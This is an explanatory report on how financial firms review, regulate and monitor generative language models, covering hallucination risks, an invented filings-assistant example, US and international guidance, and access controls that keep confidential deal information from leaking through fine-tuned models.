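# Deploying generative language models in finance: review before launch, annotation guidelines and monitoring after launch

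## What do financial firms use language models for, and what can go wrong?

A generative language model is a computer program that writes text in response to an instruction. Banks, brokers, asset managers and their software suppliers use these models to search internal files, summarise company reports, answer questions and draft messages to clients. The text reads fluently whether or not it is correct, and in finance a wrong number can lead a client into a bad investment and leave the firm responsible. Firms therefore review these systems before launch, test their answers against documents and keep checking the systems after launch.

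The model is the component that writes text. The system is everything the firm builds around it, including the document store, search software, standing instructions, filters and the screen where employees type questions. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026), 63% of financial firms said they ran internal workflows on models from outside developers. Much of what a firm can change or get wrong is therefore in the system.

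### How a system produces an answer

A language model learns from a very large body of text which words tend to follow which. It then writes one short piece of text at a time, each drawn from the likely continuations, without looking up facts. If someone asks for a company's revenue, the model produces a plausible number. That number may be correct if it appeared often enough in the training text, but it will be out of date if the company has since reported a new figure.

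The model also usually chooses among continuations partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. Tavasoli, Sharbaf and Madani (2025), in *Responsible Innovation*, see this as a problem for routine compliance checks, where the same input must give the same result. They suggest leaving such decisions to fixed rules and using the model only for the language around them.

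Because a language model doesn't look up facts on its own, firms usually add retrieval. The firm splits its documents into passages and indexes them. Search software then finds the passages that most resemble the user's question. The model receives the question and these passages, with an instruction to answer only from them, and its answer often includes a link to the source. This bases the answer on current filings, but any of these steps can fail.

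The search can fetch the wrong document. A company's annual reports repeat much of their wording from year to year, so last year's passage on revenue may match a question as well as this year's. The document may also contain false information. *Understanding and Mitigating Risks of Generative AI in Financial Services* (Gehrmann, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model can repeat false information supplied along with the question, even if its training data contained nothing wrong.

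Even with the right document, the model can take a number from the neighbouring column or report thousands as millions. If the passages do not contain an answer, it may make one up. Both errors are commonly called hallucination, which means output that the source documents contradict or do not support. A test for hallucination can miss an answer taken from the wrong document, because the answer may fully agree with the passage it came from.

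People can also introduce errors when they use the model's output. An adviser may paste an accurate internal summary that leaves out the risks into a message to a client who needed to know about them, or treat a general description of a fund as a judgment that it suits a particular retiree. The client is then misled even though every sentence is true, so comparing the model's output with the original filing will not catch the error.

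### Who uses them, and for what

The Cambridge Centre's survey, published in April 2026, covered 203 fintechs (young, technology-led finance companies) and 149 traditional institutions, and 71% of these firms had adopted generative AI. In Britain, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority published a survey of 196 firms in October 2026. About 86% of them used AI of some kind, and generative AI made up 56% of the systems they reported, according to DIGIT's *How Autonomous Are AI Agents in UK Finance?* (2026). In the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind most generative systems, made up 17% of use cases. The two British surveys covered different firms and counted slightly different things, so they show the direction of the change more clearly than its size.

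Adoption looks lower in surveys that include more small firms. *AI adoption and trends in securities markets* (2026) draws on 728 responses that the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) and national regulators collected in the third quarter of 2025. Only 12% came from firms with more than 250 staff. Finance Magnates' *Finance Firms Keep 87% of AI Use Cases Internal* reported that 395 firms, a little over half, named any use of AI. Adoption figures also depend on how the question is worded. The French markets regulator AMF (2026) found that 90% of French providers of financial services used AI or planned to do so soon. Crowdfund Insider's *France* (2026) reported that 54% of respondents had a use already in production.

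US brokers most often use generative AI to summarise documents and extract information from them, followed by question answering, then drafting, then search in everyday language. RegTech Analyst's *GenAI governance tops FINRA's 2026 agenda* takes this ranking from the 2026 oversight report of FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body. That report was FINRA's first to treat generative AI as a separate topic. The brokers' main aims were internal efficiency and finding information, according to Covington's *FINRA Highlights Trends and Risks in Member Firms' Use of GenAI* (2025).

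The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance breaks down AI use by task. Its figures cover all AI, including older techniques, and count pilots as well as finished systems, so the shares below are best read as upper limits for generative use.

| Use | A typical task for a language model | Firms at least piloting AI for it |
|---|---|---|
| Data and internal knowledge | Find the clause in the firm's policies that covers gifts | 69% |
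| Client service | Answer an account holder's question about a fee | 74% |
| Marketing and personalised messages | Write a first draft of a client newsletter | 64% |
| Investment research | Summarise a year of a company's filings | 69% of fintechs, 49% of traditional institutions |
| Regulatory compliance | Compare a new rule with existing procedures | 63% of firms advanced in AI, 34% of the others |
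| Professional financial advice | Prepare material for a client meeting | 34% of fintechs, 37% of traditional institutions |

Most of the output stays inside the firm, at least at first. Internal work accounted for 87% of the 847 uses in ESMA's survey, customer relations for 10% and investment services for 3%. In the French survey, 83% of uses were internal. EU fund managers use generative tools mainly to support human decisions, according to MLex's *EU fund managers use AI mainly to support human-driven investments, ESMA says*.

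The Cambridge figure of 74% for client service is the share of firms with any such project. ESMA's 10% is not comparable because it is a share of the principal uses that firms named, with each firm limited to three.

Firms expect their AI systems to have more contact with clients soon. In the British survey, 16% of the firms that answered in full used AI agents (systems that carry out steps as well as write) for automated customer communications, and 34% either did so or planned to within the coming year. Clients may also read text from tools described as internal. If an AI assistant drafts a note and an adviser sends it, a survey may well count the tool as internal even though the client reads what the model wrote.

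### What each kind of firm owes its clients

How much a wrong sentence matters depends on who sends it. Buy-side firms, which include mutual funds, hedge funds, pension funds and wealth managers, invest their own or other people's money. In the United States, an investment adviser may be a fiduciary, which means it must serve the client's interest and never put its own first.

Sell-side firms, such as brokers, market makers and investment banks, arrange and carry out trades. Gehrmann and colleagues describe these firms' US duties as somewhat lighter, because a broker must act in a retail client's best interest without being a full fiduciary, and owes an institution only a looser standard of suitability. But sell-side firms often hold material non-public information (which could move a security's price) about several companies at once, so a search that retrieves files from the wrong folder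 can do more damage than a wrong number.

A retail bank takes deposits from households and lends to them. Its customers are more likely to ask about a charge or a mortgage than about shares, and it owes them confidentiality, fair treatment and correct information about its own products.

Technology vendors mostly serve the other firms and owe them what the contract sets out. Financial regulators have historically had little direct authority over vendors, though Gehrmann and colleagues expect that to change. A vendor that behaves like a broker or an adviser may come under the same rules as one. A bank that buys a tool still has its own duties to its clients. In the British survey, outside suppliers provided 39% of AI systems and 53% of those that firms classed as highly material.

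### An invented example: the filings assistant

In this invented example, a wealth management firm gives its 200 advisers an assistant that answers questions from company filings and drafts notes to clients. The model comes from an outside developer. The firm supplies the filings and the search software, and an adviser reads each note before sending it.

One adviser asks what revenue Norvane Tools made in 2025 and whether it is growing. The search fetches the right document, the 2025 annual report, and the right table:

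| | 2025 | 2024 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $4.12 billion | $4.68 billion | $4.50 billion |

The model takes its figures from one column too far to the right. Its answer gives 2025 revenue as $4.68 billion, up 4% on the year before, but revenue actually fell by 12%.

The answer links to the correct report, and an adviser who searches that report for "4.68" will find it. The adviser can spot the mistake only by checking the column heading. If the search had fetched the 2024 report instead, the adviser might have received the same wrong figure, but the engineers would need to fix the search rather than the handling of tables.

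The adviser's client, a retired teacher, owns Norvane shares and wonders whether to buy more. The assistant drafts a note saying that sales are growing, when revenue has actually fallen. The adviser sends it, and the client invests another $20,000. The fall in revenue was public, so the share price probably reflected it already, and nobody could show that the error alone caused a later loss. Still, the client has taken a risk based on false information about the company.

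When the client reads about the decline elsewhere, she complains. The adviser has to defend a recommendation that rested on a wrong fact, and may lose her as a client. The firm has sent an untrue statement to an investor and must find out which of the other 199 advisers received the same answer. A shared assistant can repeat one misreading of a table in every note about Norvane, so its error can spread further than a single analyst's mistake.

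Bagattini, Brière and colleagues, in *Leveraging Large Language Models in Finance*, list the kinds of harm that 38 technology and finance experts discussed at a 2024 workshop. Several fit this case: poor service, financial distress for the client, and legal and reputational damage to the institution.

### Who answers for the system, from proposal to retirement

Large financial firms commonly divide risk control among three lines. The first is the business that wants the tool and owns its risk. For the filings assistant, this is the advisory business and its engineers. The second is the risk and compliance functions, which challenge the business and can limit or stop a launch. The third is internal audit, which checks the work of the other two.

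Their work follows the system through its life. The stages vary from firm to firm, but for the filings assistant they might run like this:

| Stage | What happens | Who leads |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal | The business writes down the purpose, the users and the uses it rules out | First line |
| Classification | The firm assigns a risk tier, which sets how much review the assistant gets | First line proposes, second line confirms |
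| Design and build | Engineers choose the model, the filings and the search method | First line, within limits from compliance |
| Validation | People who did not build the assistant test whether it works as intended and where it fails | Second line |
| Approval and launch | A committee admits the assistant, perhaps for 20 advisers at first | Both |
| Use | Staff sample answers, record complaints and retest after changes | First line, with second-line checks |
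| Retirement | The firm switches the assistant off and keeps the records it needs | First line |

Tavasoli and colleagues would have the firm first ask whether the task needs a language model at all. Looking up Norvane's revenue arguably does not, because a database of reported figures, searched by company and year, would return $4.12 billion every time. The model could then write only the sentences around the number.

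The consequence of an error is a useful guide to classification. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises US national banks, notes in its framework for examiners, OCC (2026), that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting. (The framework uses the term "super intelligence", or SI, the US administration's name since autumn 2026 for all artificial intelligence, whatever its level of ability.) By the same reasoning, the filings assistant's client notes deserve closer review than its answers to advisers, although the same model writes both.

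It is less certain how well the lines of defence work in practice. According to RegAlert's *Summary of AI Roundtables* (2026), discussions the Bank of England held with firms in late 2025 suggested that cautious second-line functions and traditional validation methods were slowing deployment. Caution is part of the second line's job, but validation methods designed for older models may well suit generative ones badly. Oversight also appears weaker after launch. Of the British firms that answered the 2026 survey in full, 94% had firm-wide AI policies, principles or standards, but only around half reported ongoing monitoring, and a similar share reported periodic reviews of their systems.

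## Which rules apply to a generative system in a financial firm?

A firm that wants to launch something like the filings assistant has to read texts of very different legal weight. Laws and binding rules come from legislatures or from regulators with rule-making power, and a firm that breaks them can face fines, lawsuits or the loss of its licence. Supervisory guidance describes what a regulator considers good practice, and a firm can depart from it without breaking the law, though it may have to explain why. Examiners' working papers set out what a regulator's staff should look at during an inspection. They put no duty on the firm, but reading them gives it a fair idea of the questions it will face.

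In the United States, the binding rules that matter most for generated text predate generative AI and concern honest communication with clients. Most American documents that address generative AI by name are guidance or working papers.

### US banks before April 2026

SR 11-7 was the main guidance on models in US banks for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve issued this supervision letter jointly with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) in April 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The letter described how a bank should develop, validate, approve and monitor its models so that wrong or misused outputs do little harm, a practice called model risk management.

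The American Banker opinion piece *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* traces the 2011 letter to the financial crisis of 2008. Before the crisis, banks relied on complex risk and valuation models that underestimated how closely losses would move together under stress, and too few people at the banks challenged the results. The letter therefore strongly emphasized effective challenge, meaning critical review by experts with enough skill, independence and standing to get a model changed.

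SR 11-7 was guidance, but banks took it very seriously. American Banker reports that the Government Accountability Office, the audit agency of Congress, classed the letter as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to submit rules to Congress before they take effect. That classification did not by itself give examiners the power to punish banks for departing from the letter.

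The agencies replaced the SR 11-7 letter in April 2026. At the same time, the OCC withdrew its handbook on model risk, a 1997 bulletin on credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering. A vendor that advertises "SR 11-7 compliance" for a generative product is citing a letter that no longer applies.

### The April 2026 guidance and its third footnote

The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued the replacement on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve numbers it SR 26-2, and the OCC numbers it Bulletin 2026-13. According to the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies expect the guidance to matter most to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in total assets. It may also be relevant to a smaller bank that relies on many complex models or does business beyond ordinary community banking.

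The agencies wrote that the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that a bank will not face supervisory criticism for failing to follow it. They added in a footnote that supervisors may still act if poor model risk management leads to a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. An examiner can therefore no longer fault a bank simply for skipping a step in the guidance, and would have to show that skipping it left the bank operating unsafely or illegally.

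In the third footnote, the agencies call generative and agentic models "novel and rapidly evolving" and place them outside the scope of the guidance. They add that a bank's own risk management and governance should guide the controls for any tool the guidance does not cover. The agencies therefore still expect a bank to control its generative systems, but the bank has to work out which controls are appropriate.

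Even without the footnote, the agencies' definition of a model would have been an awkward fit for generative systems. They define a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to turn input data into quantitative estimates. A credit-loss forecast clearly qualifies, but a generated paragraph about Norvane's annual report is hard to describe as a quantitative estimate, even if it contains a revenue figure.

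The guidance can cover some parts of a product and not others, because its principles still apply to AI that is neither generative nor agentic. The filings assistant's search software may use a statistical model to score how closely each passage matches the question, and a separate filter may estimate the probability that a draft contains a forbidden recommendation. Both produce numbers from data and neither writes text, so a large bank could reasonably treat them as models under the guidance but exclude the component that writes the answer. The distinction means little to an adviser, since all the components contribute to one answer. A bank would probably do better to review the assistant as a whole.

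The agencies also said in April that they planned to issue a request for information (a public call for comments) "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. It is unclear whether they have published it.

### What OCC examiners have looked at since November 2026

The OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026), which the agency issued on its own on 4 November as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework to help its examiners evaluate how banks use AI (the "super intelligence" of the title) in normal business. A footnote refers to the April guidance. Because the April principles cover only AI that is neither generative nor agentic, the OCC considers the new framework more applicable to generative and agentic systems.

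The framework has sixteen components in six pillars. The last column of this table lists questions an examiner might ask if a national bank gave the filings assistant to its own advisers.

| Pillar | Components | A question about the filings assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Defined purpose and permitted use | May it draft notes to clients, or only answer advisers? |
| Risk | Risk classification and criticality assessment | What happens to a client if a revenue figure is wrong, and can the bank undo it? |
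| Control | Human control, model risk management, data governance, privacy, compliance, cybersecurity | Does an adviser have to approve each note before it goes out? |
| Oversight | Governance and accountability, human control, performance monitoring, reporting and transparency | Which executive answers for the assistant? |
| Resilience | Operational resilience, cybersecurity | Can the bank switch it off and still serve clients? |
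| Assurance | Testing, documentation and auditability, vendor risk, internal audit and independent challenge | What evidence shows that the controls still work? |

Human control and cybersecurity each belong to two pillars, so the table has eighteen entries for sixteen components.

The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes several points in the OCC's framework that suit text-generating systems better than older guidance did. One is the distinction between a human in the loop, who reviews and approves an output before anyone uses it, such as an adviser who reads every client note, and a human on the loop, who watches the system and can step in, such as a supervisor who looks at a dashboard of complaints.

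The OCC also suggests that banks adapt their model risk practices to systems whose outputs vary from run to run, or that an outside developer keeps updating. Banks may monitor for rare but harmful events as well as average performance. For the filings assistant, this would mean checking for the occasional note that reports a 12% fall in revenue as growth, even when the average score is good. Banks may also classify a system again after a material change. If the developer replaces the underlying model, that might well count as a material change, even if the bank has changed nothing.

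Nearly all of this is worded as optional, with the framework describing what a bank "may" consider and what controls "could" involve. The OCC does not require a separate risk appetite for AI (a statement of how much of this risk the bank will accept), although it notes that a board may set one. It also does not expect banks to measure their own systems against the framework, according to Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026). The OCC intends to update the text regularly, so a checklist copied from the November version could soon be out of date.

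In practice, the framework will probably influence banks more than its wording suggests. Schroeder (2026) notes in the Reuters article *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* that the document is not legally binding but that banks typically comply closely with such guidance. A bank that knows its examiner may ask about sixteen subjects has a strong incentive to prepare for all of them. The incentive is weaker for firms the OCC does not supervise. The OCC, which supervises national banks and federal savings associations, issued the framework alone, and the Federal Reserve and the FDIC oversee many other banks.

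### State examiners and their questions

State agencies charter and supervise most American banks, often alongside the Federal Reserve or the FDIC. On 16 September 2026 their umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), released a guide to help state examiners assess AI. It covers state-chartered banks and state-licensed nonbank financial firms, according to the group's announcement, carried by Targeted News Service. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the guide contains questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use. *State Regulators Give Banks an AI Exam Playbook as Federal Gap Persists* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the guide extends to the generative systems that the April guidance left out.

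The guide is a working paper, and CSBS is an association of regulators, not a regulator. The guide may still affect more banks than either federal text, because states supervise about 79% of US banks, according to Pape. Most of these banks are small. CSBS's *Annual Report 2025* counts 3,472 banks with combined assets of more than $8.38 trillion, or 33% of the industry's total. The average is about $2.4 billion per bank, less than a tenth of the threshold in the April guidance. Some are large, but for a typical state bank the September guide is likely to be the closest thing to a supervisor's text on generative AI.

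Regulators now ask about AI in ordinary examinations. According to Schroeder, US regulators have been asking banks how they use, limit and monitor advanced models. State regulators are also starting to cover AI in routine supervision, and want firms to document how they use it, manage its risks and protect consumers, according to PYMNTS's *State Financial Regulators Bring AI Into the Examination Process* (2026).

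American Banker expects examiners to go into more detail, and they may ask what testing and monitoring the bank has designed specifically for generative systems and who provides effective challenge. The article also suggests that a bank should be able to list every AI tool in use, including browser extensions and personal accounts on work computers, show that staff don't paste confidential client information into these tools, and name one person who answers for each agent. These questions are the writer's forecast, but they overlap with the OCC's components on governance, privacy and monitoring.

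### Welcome flexibility, or a gap that banks fill by guesswork?

The industry's first reaction to the exclusion was favourable. According to American Banker, the American Bankers Association welcomed the April guidance for leaving room for responsible innovation. The publication agrees that applying the 2011 letter rigidly to language models had slowed careful deployment. Some of the old methods do fit these models badly. One standard check compares a model's output with what later happened, for example forecast defaults with actual defaults. A summary of an annual report contains no forecast, so a bank has to check it against the report instead.

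Another argument for flexibility is that most uses carry little risk. Campbell (2026, *Bowman*) reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's Vice Chair for Supervision, favours lighter regulation of low-risk AI. If staff use a model only to reword internal memos, full validation would cost more than the errors it prevents.

American Banker objects that the agencies removed a framework that did not fit without replacing it. In *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, Stanley (2026) similarly argues that definitive guidance may be impractical while the technology moves so fast, but that banks still have to face its risks. On this reading, each bank has to guess what an examiner will later consider safe and sound.

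Federal agencies spent the year placing agentic AI outside their guidance, and state attorneys general have asked Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has also called on regulators to drop recent policies that make it harder for examiners to criticise banks, out of concern that the policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related risks.

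Harker (2026) takes a middle position in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, arguing that the federal agencies have stopped short of rules but examiners already have some tools for checking that these systems operate safely. The OCC's framework, issued six weeks later, partly supports this view, since most of its components are familiar subjects such as vendor risk, privacy and audit.

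National banks now know from the November framework which subjects an examination is likely to cover. The framework does not specify an acceptable error rate, such as the number of wrong revenue figures per thousand answers, or how large a test has to be. A large bank with its own validation staff can set these limits and defend them. A community bank that buys a finished product may have little to go on except the vendor's figures, so it benefits less from the freedom to set its own limits.

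A client who loses money because of a false note can sue the bank, regardless of what the April guidance covers. American Banker reports that insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from standard liability policies since January, that vendors commonly cap their own liability at twelve months of fees, and that courts are holding the firm that deploys a system responsible. It also cites a 978% rise in US lawsuits related to generative AI between 2021 and 2025, but the rise started from a very small number and covers all industries, so it is a poor guide to any one bank's risk of being sued.

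### Messages to clients of US brokers and advisers

The rules on client communications are binding, and they apply to the text a client receives however the firm produced it. For brokers, the main rule is FINRA's Rule 2210, which requires communications to be fair and balanced and to give the reader a sound basis for evaluating the facts. A broker may not make a false or misleading statement, or leave out a material fact if the omission would mislead. The note telling the retired teacher that Norvane's sales are growing would break this rule. An accurate note that mentioned only the company's successes might also break it.

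Rule 2210 also determines whether a registered principal (a licensed supervisor) must approve a message before it goes out. A written or electronic message that reaches more than 25 retail investors within any 30 days is a retail communication and generally needs this approval. A message that reaches 25 or fewer is correspondence. A principal need not approve every item of correspondence in advance, but the firm must supervise it under Rule 3110, which requires a supervisory system with written procedures.

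A shared assistant can blur this boundary. Suppose brokers used the filings assistant, and in one week it drafted almost the same note about Norvane for 60 retail clients. Each broker would see a letter to a single client, but together the notes might count as one retail communication that no principal had approved. That would depend largely on how similar the notes were, which a firm can find out only by comparing drafts across its whole staff.

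FINRA applies its existing rules to generative AI and has not written a separate rulebook. In Regulatory Notice 24-09 (June 2024), it reminded brokers that its rules are technology-neutral and apply to generative tools whether a firm builds or buys them. In its published answers on advertising, FINRA says that firms are responsible for their communications whether a person or an AI system wrote them, and that chatbot messages count as correspondence, retail communications or institutional communications depending on who receives them. FINRA's 2026 oversight report suggests practices for firms to consider but adds no new duties.

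Investment advisers fall under the marketing rule of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which supervises US securities markets. The rule bans untrue statements of material fact in advertisements. An adviser must also have a reasonable basis for believing it can substantiate a material statement of fact if the SEC asks. An advertisement that describes potential benefits must give fair and balanced treatment to the material risks. A link to the source document would help a firm substantiate a generated claim, but only if someone has checked that the document supports it. In the Norvane case, the link would lead to a table that disproves the note.

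The marketing rule mainly covers communications that offer advisory services to more than one person, so a personal note about a share the client already owns would usually fall outside it. The adviser's fiduciary duty and the general ban on fraud in the Investment Advisers Act would still apply to the note. If the firm put the same text in a newsletter that advertised its services, the marketing rule would apply as well.

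Many advisers may not be ready for questions from the SEC. Shaw (2026), in *5 AI-related steps to take before the SEC examiner knocks*, reports that firms use AI more than ever, but few have clear policies on human oversight or vendor cybersecurity. Without a written policy, a firm will struggle to show that it supervised the people who sent a note, though having one doesn't make the note accurate.

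### The European Union

The EU's AI Act is binding in every member state. The Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, a narrow class in finance. This class includes AI that evaluates individuals' creditworthiness or gives them a credit score, with an exception for detecting fraud. It also includes AI that assesses risks and sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance. An assistant that answers questions about company filings belongs to neither group.

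A system's risk class depends on its use. A chatbot is not high-risk merely because it explains mortgage charges, but a system that uses the same model to judge whether applicants can repay is high-risk. A tool that summarises loan applications for a human officer is harder to classify. The Act exempts some systems that do only narrow or preparatory tasks, but not those that profile people, and summarising someone's income, debts and spending may come close to profiling.

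The high-risk duties do not yet apply. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Ordinary chatbots face a lighter duty, which requires the provider of an AI system that deals directly with people to design it so that they know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious.

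Financial law regulates the text itself more closely when it gives investment advice. Under the EU's markets directive, MiFID II, everything an investment firm tells its clients must be fair, clear and not misleading. In May 2024, ESMA reminded firms that their existing duties still apply when they use AI in retail investment services, including when staff use public chatbots without their managers' knowledge. A firm's controls must therefore also cover tools it has not approved.

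### The United Kingdom

Britain has no AI statute comparable to the EU's. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, set out its expectations on model risk in supervisory statement SS1/23, which took effect in May 2024. The statement applies to banks that have permission to calculate their regulatory capital with their own models, so it leaves out many smaller banks. Its five principles cover identifying and classifying models, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit the remaining risk.

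SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than the American guidance does, allowing qualitative inputs and outputs, which can include text. A bank operating in both countries might therefore have to list an assistant in its British model inventory while treating it as outside SR 26-2. The simplest solution is probably to apply the British standard in both countries, since the American agencies still expect some governance.

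The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates how firms treat customers, said in 2025 that it did not plan to add rules specifically for AI. Firms must follow its existing rules, which require communications with clients to be fair, clear and not misleading. Under the Consumer Duty, in force since 2023, firms must also act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and help them understand what they read. An accurate answer about a fee could therefore still fall short if most customers would misunderstand it. In January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee urged the FCA to publish practical guidance by the end of the year on how these protections apply to AI.

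### Singapore and Hong Kong

The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator, proposed guidelines on AI risk management in November 2025. The draft covers all kinds of financial institutions and includes generative AI and AI agents. A firm would keep an inventory of its AI uses, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls in proportion to the risk, from design to retirement. The proposed twelve-month transition period would start when MAS issues the final version, which may differ from the draft. Breaking a MAS guideline is not an offence, but how well a firm observes it can affect MAS's view of the firm's risk.

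Hong Kong addresses the filings assistant more directly than any of the other jurisdictions. In November 2024 its Securities and Futures Commission (SFC) issued a circular to licensed firms on generative language models. The SFC considers using a model to provide investment recommendations, advice or research to clients high-risk. For such uses it expects the firm to validate the model and keep monitoring it, test whether small changes in the wording of a question alter the answer, and have a person check the output for factual accuracy before it reaches the client. The firm should also tell clients that they are dealing with AI and that its output may be inaccurate.

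The Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), which supervises banks, issued its own circular on generative AI and consumer protection in August 2024. It expects banks to keep a human in the loop during early customer-facing use and to consider letting customers opt out where practicable. Both circulars set out supervisory expectations rather than legislation, but they come from the regulators that license the firms.

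### The texts side by side

| Jurisdiction | Text | Force | What it asks of a text-generating system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, banks | SR 26-2 and OCC Bulletin 2026-13 (April 2026) | Guidance, not enforceable | Leaves generative AI out of scope; the bank's own governance should determine the controls |
| US, national banks | OCC Bulletin 2026-54 (November 2026) | Examiners' working paper | Nothing directly; examiners may look at sixteen subjects, from purpose to audit |
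| US, state-chartered banks and licensed nonbanks | CSBS guide (September 2026) | Examiners' working paper | Nothing directly; examiners may ask about uses, risks and documents |
| US, brokers | FINRA Rules 2210 and 3110 | Binding rules | Fair and balanced messages, supervision, and a principal's approval for most retail communications |
| US, investment advisers | SEC marketing rule and Investment Advisers Act | Binding law | No untrue or misleading statements; evidence for factual claims in advertisements |
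| EU | AI Act | Binding law; high-risk duties postponed to December 2027 or later | People must know they are dealing with AI; much heavier duties for credit scoring and for life and health insurance |
| EU, investment firms | MiFID II | Binding law | Information to clients that is fair, clear and not misleading |
| UK, banks with approved capital models | PRA SS1/23 | Supervisory expectations | Inventory, classification, independent validation and limits on use |
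| UK, firms dealing with customers | FCA rules, including the Consumer Duty | Binding rules | Clear communications that customers can understand, and good outcomes for retail customers |
| Singapore | MAS guidelines on AI risk management | Proposed in November 2025; not legally binding | Inventory, risk assessment and proportionate controls throughout the system's life |
| Hong Kong, licensed securities firms | SFC circular (November 2024) | Supervisory expectations | For advice and research: validation, tests with reworded questions, human review of facts and disclosure to clients |
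| Hong Kong, banks | HKMA circular (August 2024) | Supervisory expectations | Human involvement in early customer-facing use, and an opt-out where practicable |

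## How do the rules limit a system's data and design?

Most of the duties in these texts concern people, such as who may learn a secret, how long a firm may keep a customer's address, and how a lender must explain refusing a loan. Engineers have to turn these duties into decisions about which documents the system can access, what to include in training data and what to keep in the logs.

Many of these decisions depend on whether the firm uses fine-tuning or retrieval. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of documents, often the firm's own. This changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Retrieval leaves the weights unchanged and gives the model documents along with each question.

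### Secrets and information barriers

A bank that advises on a takeover learns about it before the market does. US law requires brokers and investment advisers to adopt and enforce written policies against the misuse of material non-public information. Banks therefore put information barriers (separate teams, folders and permissions) between staff who work on confidential deals and staff who trade or advise investors.

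Shen (2025), in *GenAI on Wall Street*, gives an invented example of a breach. A sales trader asks an internal assistant to summarise the bank's recent activity in one listed share. The answer includes the average daily trading volume, but also reveals that the bank's merger team expects to sign a deal to sell the company the following Wednesday. The trader did not seek inside information but now holds it, and may have to stop dealing in the share.

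If the assistant found the deal in a file, a permission check on that file would have prevented the leak. But a model fine-tuned on deal documents can produce their contents without opening any file, so there is no file access to check. Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025), in *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, stress that a model can reveal a confidential plan by paraphrasing it, not only by repeating it word for word. This can happen in ordinary use, without an attack.

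They find the usual remedies too weak. Engineers can strip names and account numbers from the training text, but a takeover plan described there remains. An output filter can detect patterns such as account numbers, but not whether a sentence about a company came from a public filing or a deal memo. Differential privacy, a training method that adds noise so that any single record has little effect on the model, protects records one at a time. But a takeover leaves traces in hundreds of related emails and drafts, and hiding them all would require so much noise that the model would be of little use.

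Bhatt and colleagues instead propose a strict rule that lets people use a fine-tuned model only if they are allowed to read every document in its training set. Suppose the wealth manager with the filings assistant belonged to an investment bank. All 200 advisers and 10 deal bankers are allowed to read 5,000 filings and style guides, but only the bankers are allowed to read the 300 deal documents.

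| Training set | Who may use the model | Documents × users |
|---|---|---|
| All 5,300 documents | 10 bankers | 53,000 |
| The 5,000 open documents | 200 advisers and 10 bankers | 1,050,000 |

Bhatt and colleagues use the measure in the last column to balance training on many documents against serving many people. Finding the best combination of documents and people in a large firm is computationally hard, so they use a shortcut. For each distinct permission list, their method collects every document that everyone on the list may read, then adds anyone else who may read all of those documents. It keeps the combination with the highest product, which here gives the model without the deal documents.

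Their argument relies on logic more than on counts of leaks at real firms, and they work at Microsoft, which sells a fine-tuning service built on these ideas. The rule also bars people from using a model because of one document they aren't allowed to see, even though the model might never have repeated it. But the workshop report by Bagattini and colleagues lists the same danger, and a bank can't take back information about a merger once it has leaked.

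A retrieval system can check permissions for each document. It identifies the user from the login and searches only passages from documents that user may open. If a banker moves to the trading desk, the firm removes her from the deal folder's access list, and the system no longer searches that folder when she asks a question. If the firm had trained a model on the folder instead, it would have to end her access to the whole model.

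When text will leave the firm, Bhatt and colleagues would have the system check what everyone involved is allowed to read, including the recipient, not just the user. If an adviser asks for a note to the retired teacher, the assistant could draw on Norvane's public report, which both are allowed to read. It should leave out another client's file, even if the adviser is allowed to open it. If only the adviser has access to a document, the system can ask for explicit consent before using it.

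All this depends on accurate permission lists. A folder left open to all staff years ago may have done no harm while nobody knew it was there, but a good search tool will find it. Shen also suggests separate versions of the assistant for divisions on either side of a barrier, and a new approval whenever the group of users grows substantially.

A bank would do better to check access permissions in ordinary software, before any text reaches the model, than to rely on standing instructions that tell the model to keep deals secret. *Role-Conditioned Refusals* (2025), a study of access rules in language models, treats how reliably models enforce such rules as an open question.

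### Personal data, and why deletion is hard

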